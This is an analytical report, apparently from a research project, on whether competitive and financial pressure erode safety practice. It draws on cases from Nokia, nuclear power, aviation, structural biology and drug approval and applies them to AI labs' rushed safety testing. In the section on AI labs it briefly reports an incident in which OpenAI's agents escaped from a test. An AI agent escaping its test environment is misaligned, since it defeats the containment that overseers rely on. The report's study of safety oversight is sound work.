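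Vuori and Huy found that top managers at Nokia were afraid of competitors and of disappointing shareholders, while middle managers were afraid of top managers, some of whom had a reputation for shouting at people who brought bad news. Top managers pressed for faster results without conveying how serious the outside threat was. Middle managers knew that Symbian, Nokia's smartphone operating system, was falling behind, but they kept quiet or gave optimistic estimates. Top managers therefore believed the company could do more than it could, and they asked for still more.

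This supports the information prediction, but the mechanism differs from the one in the 1981 theory. The theory says that leaders under stress attend to less of the information they have, whereas Nokia's leaders received less information from their subordinates. The difference matters for a lab because a chief executive who sincerely wants to hear the case against a launch may still not hear it. Safety staff who expect a hostile reaction might soften their findings before the meeting, and the executive would have no way to tell.

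Nokia also fell back on its habit of releasing new phones to meet immediate demand, and neglected the slower job of building a better operating system. It is unclear whether control became more concentrated, because the study did not compare who made decisions before and after the iPhone appeared. The interviews also took place after Nokia had lost, and former managers of a failed company have some reason to remember being too frightened to speak up. Fear does not explain everything, since Symbian was old and would have been hard to modernize even if everyone had been candid.

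### Why nuclear operators agreed to inspect one another

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on March 28, 1979, after a relief valve stuck open. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes the informal workarounds that had become standard practice at the plant. Operators had long handled minor faults without reporting them. When several faults occurred together, the instruments gave contradictory readings, and the operators had trained only for the kinds of trouble they expected.

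The Three Mile Island accident threatened every company that ran a reactor. Regulators paused the licensing of new plants, and the public was unlikely to distinguish a careful operator from a careless one. Before the end of 1979, the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect them all. Threat rigidity would have led us to expect each company to turn inward and do more of what it already did.

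Joseph Rees's 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, is the main scholarly account of INPO. INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with the industry's best practice and reports to the company's chief executive. INPO also grades the plants and has shown the grades to the chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant does badly therefore has to face other chief executives who know that an accident there could close their own plants.

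When embarrassment failed, INPO could put pressure on companies in other ways. It spent years urging the Philadelphia Electric Company to improve its Peach Bottom plant, with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's leaders a scathing letter about their management, and the top executives left soon afterwards.

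This case gives some support to the control prediction but none to the others. The utilities accepted more central control but, unusually, gave it to an outside body, and they received more information and criticism as a result. Being inspected by competitors was also new to them, though it drew on the nuclear navy's old habit of demanding inspections. INPO's first president was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and many of its staff came from the nuclear navy. The industry was lucky to have people with this training available.

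The threat led these companies to cooperate partly because all of them stood to lose from an accident at any one plant. Under federal law, every operator could have to contribute to a common fund for the victims of a serious accident. Most utilities also had a monopoly in their own region and could pass approved costs on to customers, so a utility that spent an extra month on safety did not lose customers to a faster one. In the terms of the race models, the shared risk was large and there was almost no prize for being first.

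Companies took INPO's private warnings seriously partly because those that ignored them might have to answer to the NRC, which could close their plants. The threat also developed over months, which gave executives time to negotiate.

AI labs share one of these conditions to some extent, because a disaster caused by one lab's model could easily lead governments to restrict all of them. But labs compete for the same customers, and inspectors borrowed from a rival would see valuable trade secrets. No agency with the NRC's powers backs any agreement the labs make. They could still copy parts of INPO, such as grades that only the chief executives see, but the shared danger alone is unlikely to be enough.

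INPO's effect is also hard to measure. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply over the following years, but the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period. INPO also missed at least one serious danger, which can happen when companies that inspect one another come to accept the same things as normal. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, after the owner had postponed an inspection to keep the plant running.

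### Do the same mechanisms operate at AI labs?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are already normalizing deviance. They identify four mechanisms in the disasters they studied and look for each at frontier labs. Their case is strongest where they cite actual events.

They list production pressure first. They write that the burden of proof at labs has shifted, as it did at NASA, from people who argue for speed to people who argue for caution. They cite the 2013 race model, Felstead's proposals on antitrust law, a 2014 book on superintelligence and a paper on the rhetoric of an AI race. These works give reasons to expect the shift, but none describes a launch meeting where it happened. For Challenger, Lund and Boisjoly described the shift firsthand.

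False assurance from past success is easier to observe. If a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, a lab may take this as proof that the model and the tests are good, and then require less evidence for the next model. Barkett and colleagues mention the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. The incident shows that the danger is real, but not that OpenAI had come to accept it. OpenAI responded by creating a new test for exactly this behavior, which was the opposite of how NASA treated its first eroded O-ring. A better sign of normalization would be a series of smaller escapes that staff recorded as routine.

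As evidence of structural secrecy, Barkett and colleagues rely on safety researchers who left their labs and said publicly that products had taken priority. This testimony is firsthand, but people who resign in protest are not typical employees. Vaughan's term also covers only warnings that never reach leaders, and the researchers describe leaders who heard safety staff and overruled them at least as often.

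They consider the erosion of independent oversight perhaps the most advanced of the mechanisms, because labs define and run the tests that are supposed to restrain them. The comparison with Boeing employees certifying their own company's plane is good, but "erosion" implies that independent oversight used to be stronger. The FAA had authority and delegated it, whereas AI labs have never had a regulator of that kind, so governments would have to build oversight for the first time.

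Barkett and colleagues also argue that AI is in a worse position because mechanisms that appeared separately in the earlier disasters appear together at the labs. But in Vaughan's history of Challenger, NASA had production pressure, a belief in past success and structural secrecy all at once, and its safety offices got their money and authority from the organization they were checking.

Their argument rests on an analogy, and they concede that "consistency is not proof", since the resignations and the changes to safety policies also fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They propose checking whether each policy change followed new safety findings, which would suggest that the lab is learning, or moves by competitors, which would suggest that it is normalizing deviance.

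The test is useful, but it would not single out normalization. A lab that loosens its rules the week after a rival's launch could be acting out of fear or deliberate calculation. Normalization can happen without a rival, so its most distinctive sign would be rules that loosen after a long run of releases in which nothing went wrong.

### What cases like these can establish

Investigators wrote about Challenger and the 737 MAX because people died. Nobody has published a comparable study of the launches, possibly many, that went well after managers overruled engineers' objections. Hardy testified that the teleconference was much like earlier discussions of whether a shuttle was ready to fly, and 24 shuttle flights had returned safely before the disaster. If a similar process preceded many successful flights, it can't by itself explain the disaster, though it may have raised the risk each time.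 Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how these mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure. To measure that, researchers need data that also covers companies that were under pressure and had no accidents.

Knowing the outcome also affects what witnesses remember and what investigators look for. Two NASA managers were on the same call with Thiokol early on the evening before the launch, but one remembered Thiokol recommending a delay and the other remembered it only raising questions. Vaughan warns against judging past decisions by their results, because warnings that look obvious afterwards came among many others that led to nothing. The shuttle had anomalies on every mission, so an anomaly did not stand out.

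Investigators also bring their own ideas of what counts as a cause. The presidential commission attributed much of the Challenger accident to managers' errors and poor procedures, and left out the White House and congressional budget decisions that had strained NASA. The Columbia board gave organizational causes as much weight as technical ones. Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of its report that makes this argument, so the board's agreement with her does not independently confirm her view. None of these investigators set out to test threat rigidity, and none systematically compared who made decisions before and after a threat appeared.

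Shuttle engineers could take a booster apart and measure how much of an O-ring had burned away, but AI labs often cannot tell whether a model's odd behavior is a warning or just how the model works. That gives staff more room to explain it away. Labs also release models and updates much more often than NASA launched shuttles, so they build up reassuring experience faster. But a lab that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it or switch it off after release, while nobody could call Challenger back. This limits the harm from some mistaken releases, but it does not help once people have downloaded the model or someone has already used it to do serious harm.

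Another difference, according to Barkett and colleagues, is that people at AI labs think and write about these risks far more than people at NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. That may help, but NASA's history is a reason for doubt. After 1986 the agency reviewed its critical parts, brought engineers and astronauts into its launch reviews and set up a new safety office at headquarters. The office never got the direct authority that the commission had asked for, and later budget cuts reduced the safety staff again. In 2003, after 17 years with the lessons of Challenger, NASA's managers still accepted foam strikes.

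## Does competition or financial strain make products less safe on average?

Studies that compare many organizations, including ones where nothing went wrong, mostly link financial strain to somewhat worse safety, though they disagree about firms under the most severe strain. Competition led to less careful work in some fields and did no detectable harm in another.

### Airlines short of money

Airlines are good subjects because they can hardly hide a serious accident. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose counted every accident that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged an aircraft, about 1.3 per airline per year, and tested whether airlines had more of them per flight after a less profitable year. Using the previous year's profits matters because accidents are expensive, so low profits in the same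 year could be a result of the accident rather than its cause.

An airline whose operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4% fewer accidents the following year, after Rose allowed for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes and general changes over time. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate just misses the usual 5% significance threshold. The link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, so it probably isn't explained by some airlines having managers who are better at both making money and avoiding accidents.

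The smaller airlines seem to account for most of the effect. Rose linked a 10-point fall in margin to roughly 23% to 32% more accidents at these airlines, depending on the model, but found no clear effect at the largest carriers. The accident data are too sparse to prove that the groups differ. The difference is clearer in reports of lesser incidents at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Each extra point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reports at small airlines, while higher profits were associated with more reports at large ones. Incident reports are less reliable than accident counts, since a careful airline may report more of its incidents.

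Small shipbuilders in Audia and Greve's study became cautious about expanding when they did badly, while small airlines that did badly had more accidents. Both results fit a company that saves money wherever it can, including on safety. Rose's explanations for the airline accidents don't depend on threat rigidity either. An airline close to bankruptcy may be unable to borrow for maintenance or newer planes, and its owners would not bear the full cost of a crash.

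Peter Madsen's 2013 study of 133 US airlines, however, found that airlines were safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. A plausible reason is that an airline just short of its goal can reach it by making small cuts, while an airline far below its goal can't and one far above it doesn't need to.

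If an airline's margin drops from 10% to −5%, Rose's estimates imply more accidents the next year, while Madsen's imply fewer. Part of the disagreement may come from method, because Rose fitted a single slope to each group of airlines, which cannot reveal a peak in the middle. Madsen also studied a later period and many more airlines. Both would expect an airline to be relatively dangerous if it makes very little money every year and is always close to its modest profit goal.

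Henrich Greve, of the shipbuilding study, and Vibha Gaba studied airlines' decisions as well as their accidents. INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious highly profitable ones* describes their finding that underperforming airlines were more likely than prosperous ones to replace aircraft to improve safety. They had expected this, because managers whose company might not survive a scandal have more reason to avoid one. But they acknowledge good evidence that safety records get worse when margins are low.

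Both things could be true of the same airline. Top executives decide which aircraft to buy and sell, and they know what a crash would do to the company. Lower-level staff decide how to fit maintenance into a tighter schedule, and may think mostly about meeting it. A struggling AI lab could behave the same way, with executives funding a prominent safety program while product teams cut days from testing.

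### Just reaching the forecast

Madsen's idea that danger peaks near a target has some support from outside aviation. Stock analysts publish forecasts of a company's earnings, and investors punish companies that fall short. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found more injuries at firms that met or barely beat the forecasts than at firms that missed them or at firms that beat them comfortably.

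The researchers used injury records that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration collected from individual stores and factories. The injuries were fairly severe and led to time off work or professional medical attention, as the researchers explain in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). From 35,350 annual observations of 868 firms, they estimated that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in periods when a firm narrowly met its earnings forecast, according to *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (MEC&F Expert Engineers, 2017), a repost of their own article. *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* (OHS Insider) gives the raw comparison as about one worker in 24 injured each year at those firms and one in 27 at other firms.

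Caskey and Ozel also found that the extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes safety training and equipment, suggesting how pressure to meet a forecast could lead to injuries. But the pressure may not be the cause, because firms don't land just above a forecast at random. A factory that gets a rush of orders late in the quarter may work its staff harder, injure more of them and reach the forecast because of the orders, without anyone cutting corners. The sample also leaves out financial firms and regulated industries, so the results are weak evidence about companies with a strict safety regulator.

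The analysts who create this pressure may also limit its effect on safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms with more analysts following them had lower injury rates, and that the association was stronger where internal governance was weak or few workers belonged to a union. Managers also talked about safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts were listening. The lower injury rates could be because larger and better-run firms attract more analysts, but the result is still some evidence that the stock market doesn't only make firms less safe.

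### Racing to solve a protein

Researchers can rarely measure both how strong competition was and how well people did the work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures both in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The paper studies the quality of research, not safety, but its design is the most informative of those covered here.

To determine a protein's structure, a scientist grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and builds a model from the resulting pattern. Journals require the scientist to upload the structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores it on how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the model fits a portion of the data that the scientist set aside, and how many of the protein's angles look physically unrealistic. Hill and Stein combined these scores into one quality index.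 The archive also records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it uploaded the structure, so Hill and Stein could see how long the work in between took.

Hill and Stein counted a project as a race if a second team had already uploaded the same or a very similar protein when the winning team's structure came out. By this definition, only about 8% of ordinary projects were races. But scientists hurry because a rival might exist, and the archive doesn't record that fear. Hill and Stein therefore estimated each protein's potential, meaning how often other scientists would probably cite the result, from facts known in advance, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. As they expected, proteins with more potential attracted more rivals. A race was about 60% more likely for a protein at the 90th percentile of potential than for one at the 10th.

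High-potential structures were also worse, but they might have been harder to solve. Controlling for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the gap in quality by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein then looked at structural genomics groups, which have much less reason to race. These groups have public funding to map as many protein shapes as possible, and they publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If difficulty alone explained the gap, the quality of their work should fall as steeply with potential as everyone else's.

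Quality fell less steeply with predicted citations for the genomics groups than for ordinary teams. Hill and Stein estimate that each extra percentile of predicted citations lowers the quality index by 0.0082 standard deviations for the genomics groups and 0.0203 for ordinary teams. The figures below multiply these estimates by 32, the number of percentiles between high- and low-potential proteins.

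| Change from a low- to a high-potential protein | Ordinary teams | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (standard deviations) | −0.65 | −0.26 |
| Time from X-ray data to upload | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer |

Hill and Stein attribute the differences between the columns, about 0.4 standard deviations of quality and four months of work, to competition. On the projects with the least potential, which attract few rivals, the two kinds of team did work of similar quality, so the genomics groups probably weren't just better at the job.

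The comparison still assumes that important proteins are harder to the same degree for both kinds of team, which nobody can fully check. The genomics groups had more people on each structure and tended to choose simpler ones. Another problem is that teams in actual races worked faster than other teams, but a direct comparison shows almost no difference in quality. Hill and Stein attribute this to their crude measure of races. To get around it, they used the fact that human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and estimated that this difference makes the work two months shorter and 0.2 standard deviations worse. That effect is large for so few extra races, so either scientists fear rivals far more often than they have them, or human proteins differ in some other way that affects quality.

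Hill and Stein studied the decision more directly in a survey experiment. They asked scientists to imagine a project and told them, at random, that another team was either very likely or very unlikely to be working on the same thing. Among 309 structural biologists, those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who didn't. They also planned fewer quality checks, but scored only 3.4% lower on that measure. Replies from more than 8,000 scientists in other fields were much the same. Only about one in ten of the people contacted answered, and it is easy to keep every check in an imaginary project. Still, the scientists seem to have responded deliberately to a rival they knew about, shortening their schedules much more than they cut the checks they could name.

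Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. A company can also fix an unsafe product after release, but someone may already have been hurt.

### When customers want the inspector to be lenient

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. The state sets the price of a test, but a garage that passes a car may keep its owner as a repair customer for years. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Each additional competitor mattered less than the one before, and the effect continued up to about the sixth.

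Neighborhoods with many garages might also have cleaner cars, so a higher pass rate alone doesn't prove fraud. Bennett and colleagues used a change in the testing rules to separate the two explanations. From 2004, cars built in 1996 or later had a computerized test, while older cars still had a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can cheat by making a temporary adjustment or testing a different car. Competition increased leniency more for the older cars, whose results were easier to manipulate, and cleaner cars would not explain that difference. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave also responded less to competitors. The evidence is indirect, since nobody watched the mechanics, but the findings are consistent with each other.

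New garages facing established competitors were the most lenient. They had few customers, poor odds of survival and no way to attract people with a lower price. The result resembles both the one for small airlines and a finding that Barry Staw and a colleague published in 1975, six years before the threat-rigidity paper. Bennett and colleagues cite the 1975 study as showing, across a broad sample of corporations, that firms in harsher markets broke the law more often.

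Competition did harm here because customers wanted false passes, which benefit the motorist but leave other people breathing the exhaust. Bennett and colleagues point to a similar case in finance, where companies pay agencies to rate their bonds. After a third large agency entered the market, ratings rose and became less accurate.

### When an accident stops the revenue

The main evidence on the other side comes from American nuclear plants. Most of the utilities that founded INPO after Three Mile Island had regional monopolies. Starting in the late 1990s, deregulation exposed many reactors to competition, and utilities sold about half of them to independent companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

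Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in several safety measures at reactors that were sold with changes at the rest. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors produced more electricity. In a summary for general readers, Hausman explained that managers in a competitive market have a reason to avoid safety incidents. A reactor that has shut down has nothing to sell, and its owner can no longer count on a regulator to let it recover the cost from customers.

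The improvement in nuclear safety after deregulation may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reexamined one of the main measures, unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered flaws in the method and data, they found a much smaller effect, which became statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman's *Comment* (2019) responded to their criticisms. Neither side reports that safety got worse.

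That claim is weaker than it may sound. Shutdowns are common enough to count, but a plant can have few of them and still be becoming more likely to have a disaster. The sales also changed who ran the reactors, and a company that specializes in nuclear plants may run them better for reasons unrelated to competition. The results are also limited evidence about plants in financial trouble. Hausman (2014) noted that some plants might struggle to stay profitable in the longer run, and competition could affect a plant that is losing money differently from one that earns money every hour it runs.

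Airline deregulation is a second, rougher example. The United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, and Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate safety.

### Approving a drug before the deadline

A deadline can hurry people who have no competitor at all. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has target dates for its decisions on new drugs. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Carpenter and colleagues presented evidence that drugs approved shortly before these dates were more likely to have safety problems once they were on the market. The FDA disputed the finding and was preparing a rebuttal at the time, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*

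The obvious weakness is that reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and argue about the doubtful ones until the last few weeks. Those late approvals would then cause more problems even if the deadline had no effect on reviewers' judgment. Comparisons involving the FDA's faster pathways have the same weakness. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* notes that drugs on these pathways are more often subject to later safety warnings and withdrawals than drugs on the standard pathway. But the agency reserves accelerated approval for serious conditions and grants it on early signs of benefit, so it may be deliberately accepting more risk.

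Researchers studying AI labs would face the same problem. If models launched exactly on their planned dates turned out to be less safe, staff might have rushed, or they might have already been worried about those models and used all the available time to work on them.

### What seems to decide the direction

The results are easier to understand if we consider who notices poor safety and who bears the consequences. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, observes that safety may be the most important quality an airline offers, yet airlines rarely compete on it openly. Passengers can quickly compare fares and schedules, but they can't easily compare maintenance. When buyers can't judge safety, a firm that reduces it loses few customers until something goes wrong.

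Competition improves safety only if buyers can see how safe a product is, want it to be safe, and will pay or wait for that safety. Visibility alone isn't enough. The Protein Data Bank publishes the quality of every structure, but teams racing each other still did worse work because the credit went to whoever finished first. The garages' customers could see exactly how strict an inspection was, and they preferred the lax ones.

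Even when customers can't judge safety, a firm can have a reason to prevent accidents if they would cost it money. Reactor owners lose revenue as soon as a plant shuts down, while a garage loses nothing when a polluting car goes back on the road. A firm close to bankruptcy is in between, because an accident could cost more than the company is worth and the owners would never pay the rest.

Regulators matter too, though these studies can't show how much. They could close nuclear plants and ground airlines, and neither industry became detectably more dangerous when competition increased. Rose suggests that the FAA may watch the largest airlines more closely, which could explain why their safety varied less with profits. In New York, garages did the inspections, and the state had limited means of checking them. Boeing was more like the garages, because its own employees did much of the certification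 work on the 737 MAX.

Being near a target seems to make safety worse, at least among airlines and firms with earnings forecasts. But the evidence covers only a handful of industries that differ in many other ways, and anyone who sorts them after seeing the results can find a pattern. Confirming this pattern would require a study of firms that differ in only one of these conditions.

Most of these researchers counted outcomes such as accidents, injuries and passed tests, and did not observe how people made decisions. An airline with too little money for maintenance would look the same in Rose's data as one whose managers had stopped listening to mechanics. Madsen doubts that people at airlines consciously decide to cut safety to hit a profit target. That is consistent with narrowed attention, but an accident record cannot confirm it. The studies therefore provide much stronger evidence that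 pressure can reduce safety than that threat rigidity is the reason.

### Which of these conditions hold at AI labs?

Customers of AI labs can see only some kinds of safety. A business notices if a model deletes its files or leaks its data, and it can switch to a competitor, so rivalry probably pushes labs to fix these faults. A business has no similar way to notice that a model would help a stranger build a weapon. The victims would mostly be people who had never bought anything from the lab, like the people who breathe the exhaust from a car that should have failed its emissions test.

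Some customers also want fewer safeguards. Refusals annoy people with legitimate requests, as OpenAI acknowledged when it limited Astra's cyber tools. Anthropic lost business from the US Defense Department because it restricted how the department could use Claude. This is the pressure that Bennett and colleagues describe, though no fraud was involved.

System cards give outsiders some information, but the labs write them. The assessors who began working inside OpenAI in November 2026 should make the company's safety work easier to judge. But the bond-rating example suggests that assessors who depend on a lab for access or future work may hesitate to be the strictest in the field.

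An accident does not automatically cut off an AI lab's income the way a shutdown cuts off a nuclear plant's. OpenAI still released Astra the same summer as the Hugging Face incident. A much worse accident could bring lawsuits or government restrictions, but restrictions would probably apply to the whole industry, so the lab that caused the accident would bear only part of the losses.

No regulator checks frontier labs the way the NRC checks reactors. California requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and the White House accord provides for audits but no penalties. In this respect labs are closer to New York's garages than to nuclear plants, although the garages had to apply a standard that someone else had written.

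It is harder to judge how close a lab is to its target. Labs constantly compare themselves on the same benchmarks, and the leaders are often close enough that a few weeks of work could change the order. If airlines are any guide, being this close is more dangerous than being too far behind to catch up. A publicly traded lab also has quarterly earnings forecasts to meet, and releasing a model before the quarter ends is an easy way to meet one.

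## Have labs under pressure concentrated control and narrowed what they test and hear?

Labs facing a strong rival have several times given safety reviewers less time than the reviewers wanted, and a manager at Google reportedly overruled the company's reviewers. The evidence that pressure moves decisions to fewer people is weaker. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also let outsiders see more of their safety work than before, even while competing hard with each other.

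Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from the companies or from employees who talked to reporters. Those employees are probably unhappier with a launch than the ones who stay quiet, and companies rarely announce that they rushed. Dates are more reliable, and they can show whether a change came before the threat that supposedly caused it.

### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had largely kept it from the public. According to CNBC, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told employees in December that the company had to be more careful than a small startup because it had more reputation to lose. Google also declared a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of Search, as Goldman (2025) recalled in Fortune. Search earned more than half of the parent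 company's revenue, so Google's leaders had reason to fear a serious loss.

The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Pichai had brought Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into meetings about AI strategy, three years after they gave up their executive jobs. An internal presentation included a proposal to "recalibrate" the level of risk the company would accept. Google also set up a "Green Lane", through which it pressed the employees who review products for fairness and ethics to approve AI products faster.

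In March 2023 some of those reviewers concluded that Bard, Google's competitor to ChatGPT, was not ready because it could cause harm. Bloomberg reported that their director, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai said she had added risks to the reviewers' list and passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Google opened Bard to the public on March 21, about sixteen weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

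On either account, someone more senior than the reviewers made the decision, which fits the control prediction, as does the founders' return. But disputed launches go to senior people at most companies, and nobody has shown that Google handled them differently before ChatGPT. The evidence fits the information prediction less well, because if Gennai is right, the senior leaders heard the case against the launch and went ahead anyway.

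Incentives could explain that decision. Once millions of people were using a chatbot that made things up, releasing another one would do less damage to Google's reputation, and waiting would hurt the company more. The Green Lane is somewhat harder to explain this way, because it hurried the reviewers before they had assessed how risky each product was.

Google's conflicts with its internal critics began before ChatGPT became a competitive threat. The two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, lost their jobs in disputes with management in December 2020 and February 2021. ChatGPT may have made the reviewers' position worse, but it can't be the original reason their influence was limited.

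### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had invited staff to a launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the Post. The Wall Street Journal later reported that safety staff had nine days and worked 20 hours a day. It also reported that a fuller analysis after the launch found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion.

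OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Its August 2024 system card supports part of this defense. More than 100 outside experts tested versions of the model from early March to late June. In the card, OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as borderline medium, and its rules allowed it to release a model rated medium.

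So OpenAI had been gathering evidence for two months before the launch, and the single week covered only its formal tests for the worst dangers. But those tests could have stopped the launch. If a company sets the date before it runs the tests, acting on a worrying result means changing everyone's plans. The short testing period supports the information prediction, because the people deciding had weaker evidence than a few more weeks would have given them.

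It is less clear that OpenAI was under threat. A rival's conference is an ordinary event, and OpenAI was widely seen as the leader at the time. It may have hurried because it saw an opportunity to upstage Google. There is also no earlier launch to compare this one with, because GPT-4o was OpenAI's first major model under the safety framework it had adopted the previous December. The Post's sources could say that a week was too short, but they couldn't say how long OpenAI would have taken if Google had held its conference in June.

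### Days for o3

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model at a much lower price. Altman wrote a week later that it was "invigorating" to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Labs rarely state so directly that a rival changed their schedule, although Altman described DeepSeek as a stimulus rather than a danger.

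In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models. Eight people familiar with the matter said the tests had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing risks, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), Investing.com's summary of the report. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for the new model, o3. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, called the change "reckless" and said that more capable models required more caution.

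OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its process more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That is plausible for tests with a fixed set of questions, because a computer can run thousands of questions overnight, and a lab that used to pay people to run them would lose nothing by finishing sooner. But someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. Automation does little to speed up the discovery of capabilities that nobody has yet written a test for.

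Some dangers also take time to develop. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the examples of problems with swarms of agents, long tasks and memory. It proposes a legal minimum of 10 days of testing before a lab can use a new model internally, and that minimum might rise to 90 days.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had said it would run one of its more demanding tests but had done so only in a limited way and with an older, less capable model. In this test, testers train a special version of a model on, for example, biology data that would help someone make a virus more transmissible, to find out how much harm the model could do in the wrong hands. Threat rigidity predicts that a lab will skip a slow and unfamiliar test while running many familiar ones. A lab that was merely saving money would probably do the same, since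 training a special version is expensive.

Six months is a poor baseline, however, because GPT-4 was a large jump from anything OpenAI had released, and no rival had a comparable product when the testing began in 2022. By 2025 the company was releasing several models a year, most of them closer to the one before. Testing periods had also begun to shrink before DeepSeek's launch, with GPT-4o tested for only a week, though DeepSeek may still have hurried o3.

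These reports are good evidence that testers had less time and believed they were missing things, but weaker evidence about what OpenAI's leaders knew. Establishing what the leaders knew would require finding out which results arrived after the decision and which tests were never run for lack of time.

### OpenAI's code red

The threat to OpenAI with the clearest date is Google's Gemini 3, released on November 18, 2025. Altman declared a "code red" in a memo on December 1, according to Business Chief's *Why Has Sam Altman Declared Code Red Over Google’s Gemini 3?* Code red is the highest of the company's three alert levels, according to Oreskovic (2025) in Fortune. Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and asked staff to delay other projects, including autonomous agents and advertising, according to people familiar with the memo cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT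 Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

Altman also predicted in the memo that a model OpenAI was about to release would beat Gemini 3, according to The Information. So he attributed the threat to an outsider and expected to win. The 1981 theory predicts tighter control under those conditions.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and its system card on December 11. TechCrunch reported that some employees had asked for a later launch so they could improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came out that week.

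During the code red, an executive narrowed what people worked on, which is different from narrowing what the executives knew. The projects Altman delayed were commercial, and the employees who wanted more time wanted it to improve the product. None of this establishes that OpenAI shortened its safety tests or that fewer people than usual approved the launch. Delaying autonomous agents may even have reduced risk for a while, since an agent can do more damage than a chatbot.

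OpenAI had declared code reds before this one. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company declared one whenever it wanted a "focusing effort" on one topic. If staff have practiced dropping everything for a single goal, the episode fits the prediction about routines better than the other two.

### Meta's smaller teams and automated reviews

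In early 2025 DeepSeek's R1, which was free to download, threatened Meta's position as the leading maker of free models, and in April Meta's own Llama 4 disappointed developers. In June Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put the company's AI work under a new division led by Alexandr Wang, who had just joined from the data company Scale AI.

That October Wang cut about 600 jobs from the division. In a memo obtained by Axios, Wang told staff that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". This is close to what threat rigidity predicts about control, though Wang presented it as an advantage. But the division had inherited overlapping teams from several parts of Meta, and a new manager might have merged them even without a threat. The memo was also about building AI in general, so we can't tell from it who decides whether a model is safe.

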